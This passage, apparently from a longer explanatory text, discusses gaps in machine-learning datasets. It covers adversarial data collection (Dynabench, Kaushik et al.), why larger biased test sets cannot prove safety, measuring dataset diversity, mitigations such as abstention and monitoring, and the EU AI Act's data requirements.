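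*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) presents a website that organises a similar search for language tasks. A person writes an example and immediately sees how the model answers. If the model is wrong, other people check that the example is fair. The developers then train a new model on the collected examples, and people write the next round of examples against that model. This *adversarial data collection* resembles the paid searches for confident mistakes described earlier, except that the mistakes also become training data.

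The website's hate speech project ran for four rounds. It began with a language model that had learned from 470,000 hateful and abusive statements, and trained analysts tried to fool each new version. For about half the entries in the last three rounds, the analysts also wrote a second version, changing as little as possible to reverse the correct label. The final model scored 94% on HateCheck, a separate set of diagnostic tests, and did better than the models HateCheck's makers had tested. In an earlier project on whether one sentence follows from another, paid workers eventually fooled the model in fewer than one attempt in ten.

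But a model that does well against people trying to fool it may not do well in ordinary use. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) tested this difference with a randomised experiment in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. They showed workers short passages from Wikipedia and asked them to write five questions about each. Some, chosen at random, earned a bonus of 15 cents for every question that a model got wrong, while the others just wrote questions. Both groups had the same passages and base pay, so any difference in the questions came from the attempt to fool a model.

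The team then trained three language models on equal numbers of questions from each group. The table shows average results for one of them, RoBERTa, using questions that workers had aimed at a different model, BERT. The scores are the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference answer. The "original" set has 23,100 questions from an existing dataset, and each of the other sets has about 11,300.

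| Training questions | Three adversarial tests | Twelve other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24.3 | 43.9 |
| Adversarial, whether or not they fooled BERT | 33.5 | 42.6 |
| Adversarial, only those that fooled BERT | 32.8 | 38.0 |
| Original | 26.7 | 46.6 |
| Original + ordinary | 28.7 | 47.7 |
| Original + adversarial, whether or not they fooled BERT | 37.0 | 47.0 |
| Original + only those that fooled BERT | 36.9 | 42.2 |

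Training on adversarial questions greatly improved results on other adversarial tests but slightly lowered the average across the twelve other datasets. One of the twelve, DROP, was also built adversarially, and the loss would be a little larger without it. Expanding the original data with only the questions that had fooled the model worked worst, lowering RoBERTa's average from 46.6 to 42.2 even though the training set was 50% larger. When BERT was trained instead, ordinary questions gave significantly better results than adversarial ones on nine of the twelve datasets, by more than ten points on six of them.

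This is likely because the bonus changed what people asked about. BERT was probably good at questions about dates, so workers learned to avoid them. Of the 1,130 ordinary validation questions, 148 began with "when", compared with 50 of the 1,130 that fooled BERT. Including only examples that the current model fails on creates a new selection bias. It leaves out much of what the model did well, and a model trained only on these examples can get worse at those tasks.

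Mixing in other data reduces the harm. When the original questions were included in training, models trained on the full set of adversarial questions scored within a point of those trained on ordinary ones on the twelve datasets, and about eight points higher on the adversarial tests. Kiela and colleagues also recommend such mixtures, citing an earlier study in which training on adversarial questions alone lowered performance on ordinary ones but training on a combination did not. They also advise testing every new model on all the earlier rounds, because people may focus so much on the latest weakness that the model can no longer handle older ones.

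A newer result from robotics is more favourable, although its method shares little more than a name with the earlier work. In *Adversarial Data Collection* (2025), people disturbed the scene and changed the instructions while a human operator showed a robot what to do. The paper reports that robots trained this way coped better with ambiguous instructions and unfamiliar arrangements of objects than robots trained on larger conventional datasets. Because the collectors didn't choose cases by whether a model failed on them, the result mainly supports adding variety, as Madan and colleagues' experiments did, and provides little evidence about the risk that Kaushik's team measured.

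### Why more images can't prove that a model is safe

However a developer chooses the new examples, somebody has to decide when there are enough. In *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction: Why You Will Never Have Enough Images*, Goldman and Tsotsos (2024) argue that developers can't tell this from any number of test images unless those are a random sample of the images the model will be used on.

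The argument comes from survey statistics. Let N be the number of images in the population and n the much smaller number in the test set. Let ρ (rho) be the correlation, across the whole population, between an image's being in the test set and the model's being right about it. Then, approximately:

average squared error of the measured accuracy = average of ρ² × (N / n) × σ²

Here σ² is the variance of the model's correctness, which is at most 1/4. In a random sample, ρ differs from zero only by chance, and ρ² averages about 1/N. N then cancels out, leaving σ²/n, so a larger test gives a more accurate result.

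The formula also shows why a larger test doesn't correct a biased sample. If all the test images come from a website whose pictures are unusually easy, collecting a thousand times as many multiplies n by a thousand and ρ² by about as much, so the error stays the same. Goldman and Tsotsos cite a survey of 250,000 people that was no more accurate than a random sample of 10.

No one can calculate ρ from the test set alone, because that would require knowing how the model performs on images outside the test set. Balancing a dataset by region, skin tone or weather removes the bias caused by those factors but leaves the bias caused by others.

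They overstate one result. They calculate that a test set would need to contain half of all possible images to bring the average error down to about 5 points. This assumes a correlation of about 0.1, but by their own upper limit on this correlation, a sample can only reach that value if it contains at least about 1% of the population. Real test sets contain far less than that, so the calculation doesn't establish that real test scores are far from the truth. A biased test set could still be badly wrong, and its size is no reason to trust it.

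Goldman and Tsotsos limit the argument to uses where someone must show that failures are rarer than a set threshold. One target they cite for road vehicles is no more than one failure in 100 million hours of driving. By the 3/n rule, showing this would take about 300 million hours without a failure, even with a random sample. Someone who only wants to know which of two very different models is better can still learn a lot from a biased test, as the repeat of ImageNet's test showed.

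Random samples are sometimes available. A hospital can test a model on every X-ray it took in a year, which is a fair test for that hospital as long as its X-rays don't change much from year to year. Applying the result to a neighbouring hospital also requires assuming that the two hospitals' X-rays are alike, and Zech's team found that this assumption can easily fail.

Where random sampling is impossible, Goldman and Tsotsos recommend examining how a model reaches its decisions. This could reveal that a detector recognises ships by the water around them. But people would still have to choose which images to examine, and that choice could also be biased.

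### Defining diversity before claiming it

Even if nobody can show that a dataset covers everything, its makers can state what it was meant to cover and check whether it does. Zhao, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Measure Dataset Diversity, Don't Just Claim It*, reviewed 135 image and text datasets whose makers presented them as diverse or less biased. Only 52.9% came with an explicit justification of the need for diverse data. The makers also used "diverse" to mean very different things. Several promised pictures in diverse weather, for example, but one dataset distinguished nine kinds of weather and another only three.

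"Measure Dataset Diversity, Don't Just Claim It" proposes borrowing a procedure from the social sciences, where researchers often measure abstract qualities. A dataset's makers would first define the diversity they want, then choose something countable to represent it, and finally test whether the result is reliable and measures what they intended. To test reliability, they could repeat the collection and see whether the same variety appears. To test whether it measures the right thing, they could train a model on their dataset and try it on others that claim the same kind of diversity, much as Torralba and Efros did.

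Zhao and colleagues apply this to SA-1B, a collection of 11 million pictures intended to be geographically diverse. Its makers inferred each picture's country from place names in its caption, using a program that could confuse the US state of Georgia with the country. Even if the country labels were correct, all the pictures from a country could come from its capital. The makers reported how many pictures came from each country, but Zhao and colleagues also want evidence that the objects in them vary by region.

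For nearly half the datasets (48.5%), the evidence was instead the performance of a model trained on them. This can mislead, because a model's score may rise when it finds a shortcut.

The proposal would make it much easier to check claims that a dataset is diverse, but it's a position paper and doesn't test whether datasets made this way produce better models. Somebody also has to name a dimension before diversity can be measured along it, so a collection could pass every check for country, income and weather and still show every mug the right way up.

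### Working around a gap

Some gaps are too expensive to fill, and others are unknown. Developers can still limit the damage by having the model decline unfamiliar inputs, restricting where people use it, documenting the data, and watching for failures after release.

A model that *abstains*, or declines to answer, passes the case to a person. The model in the earlier example errs on 2% of familiar inputs and 60% of unfamiliar ones, which make up 10% of use, so its overall error rate is 7.8%. Suppose a detector catches 80% of the unfamiliar inputs but also rejects 5% of the familiar ones. The model then answers 87.5% of all inputs and errs on 3.3% of those. People have to handle the remaining 12.5%, more than a third of which are familiar inputs that the model would probably have answered correctly.

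These figures are invented, and the real benefit depends on how many unfamiliar inputs the detector catches. Goldman and Tsotsos expect such detectors to reduce errors by some margin, but point out that developers measure a detector's accuracy on test sets, which are subject to selection bias like any others. A detector that reliably flags cartoons and X-rays may not flag an unfamiliar kind of kitchen. The two also note that a self-driving car on a motorway can't safely abstain when the view becomes unfamiliar. Abstention works best where a person is available and a delay does little harm.

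Restricting a system to the settings where it has been tested avoids the need to recognise each unfamiliar input. A hospital might use a model only for the kinds of patient and X-ray machine on which it has checked the results. This can make the tool much less useful, as Epic's advice about early blood counts did at Michigan. The restriction also protects patients only if staff follow it.

Documentation lets people spot a gap before they use the data, as a list of sources could have done for the COVID-19 X-rays. But this information is often missing. Zhao and colleagues' review included 21 datasets that sampled the real world directly, and for 13 of them the makers didn't report where and when the data was captured, or who captured it. For about three quarters of all 135 datasets, the makers didn't mention the limits of their method. Zhao and colleagues partly attribute this to research culture,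 which rewards new models more than careful data work. Their review doesn't measure whether better documentation reduces failures.

Monitoring after release is useful because it uses real inputs, including kinds that nobody thought to collect. Random checks can still miss a rare problem. If one input in 10,000 is of a kind that the model often gets wrong, a random sample of 3,000 has about a 74% chance of containing none. User complaints could reveal the pattern much sooner, if users can tell that the answer is wrong and have somewhere to report it.

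The best-measured effect of outside checking is the drop in errors at the three face analysis companies named in the first audit. That audit tested a group its researchers had chosen in advance, so it is only indirect evidence of what routine monitoring would find.

### What EU law requires of the data

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, turns several of these practices into legal duties for systems it classifies as high-risk. Under Article 10, the data used to train and test these systems must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete, all in view of the system's intended purpose. The data must also have suitable statistical properties, including for the people on whom the system is meant to be used, and reflect the particular geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of that use.

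Article 10 also requires developers to record where the data came from and state what they assume the data represent. They must look for biases that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps against any they find. They must also identify gaps in the data that would prevent compliance and work out how to address them.

None of these duties apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for some systems and August 2027 for others, but a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as deciding who gets a job or a loan, and on 2 August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in products already under EU safety law, such as lifts. There is therefore no evidence yet of how Article 10 affects the number of failures.

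The text does not limit representativeness to gaps that a developer has noticed. A recruitment system whose data lack a common kind of applicant could fall short even if its developer had never thought of those applicants. The required work should also reveal some unknown gaps. A developer who has to write down "these applications represent everyone who applies for office jobs in Spain" may realise that they all came from one website in Madrid.

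Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires data to be "sufficiently representative" but sets no numerical threshold, and a developer can demonstrate representativeness only for properties that somebody has recorded. Article 42 makes compliance easier by presuming that a system meets the requirement to account for its intended setting if it was trained and tested on data reflecting that setting. Data could reflect Spain's regions, ages and occupations and still omit people who returned to work after a long illness, because neither the company nor an inspector would have a reason to count them.

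The Act's monitoring provision, Article 72, is more likely to reveal such a gap in the data. It requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on their performance throughout their lifetime. If rejected applicants complain, or a random check finds several with the same gap in their CVs, the provider can identify the group and look for it in the training data, though the system will already have turned some of them down.
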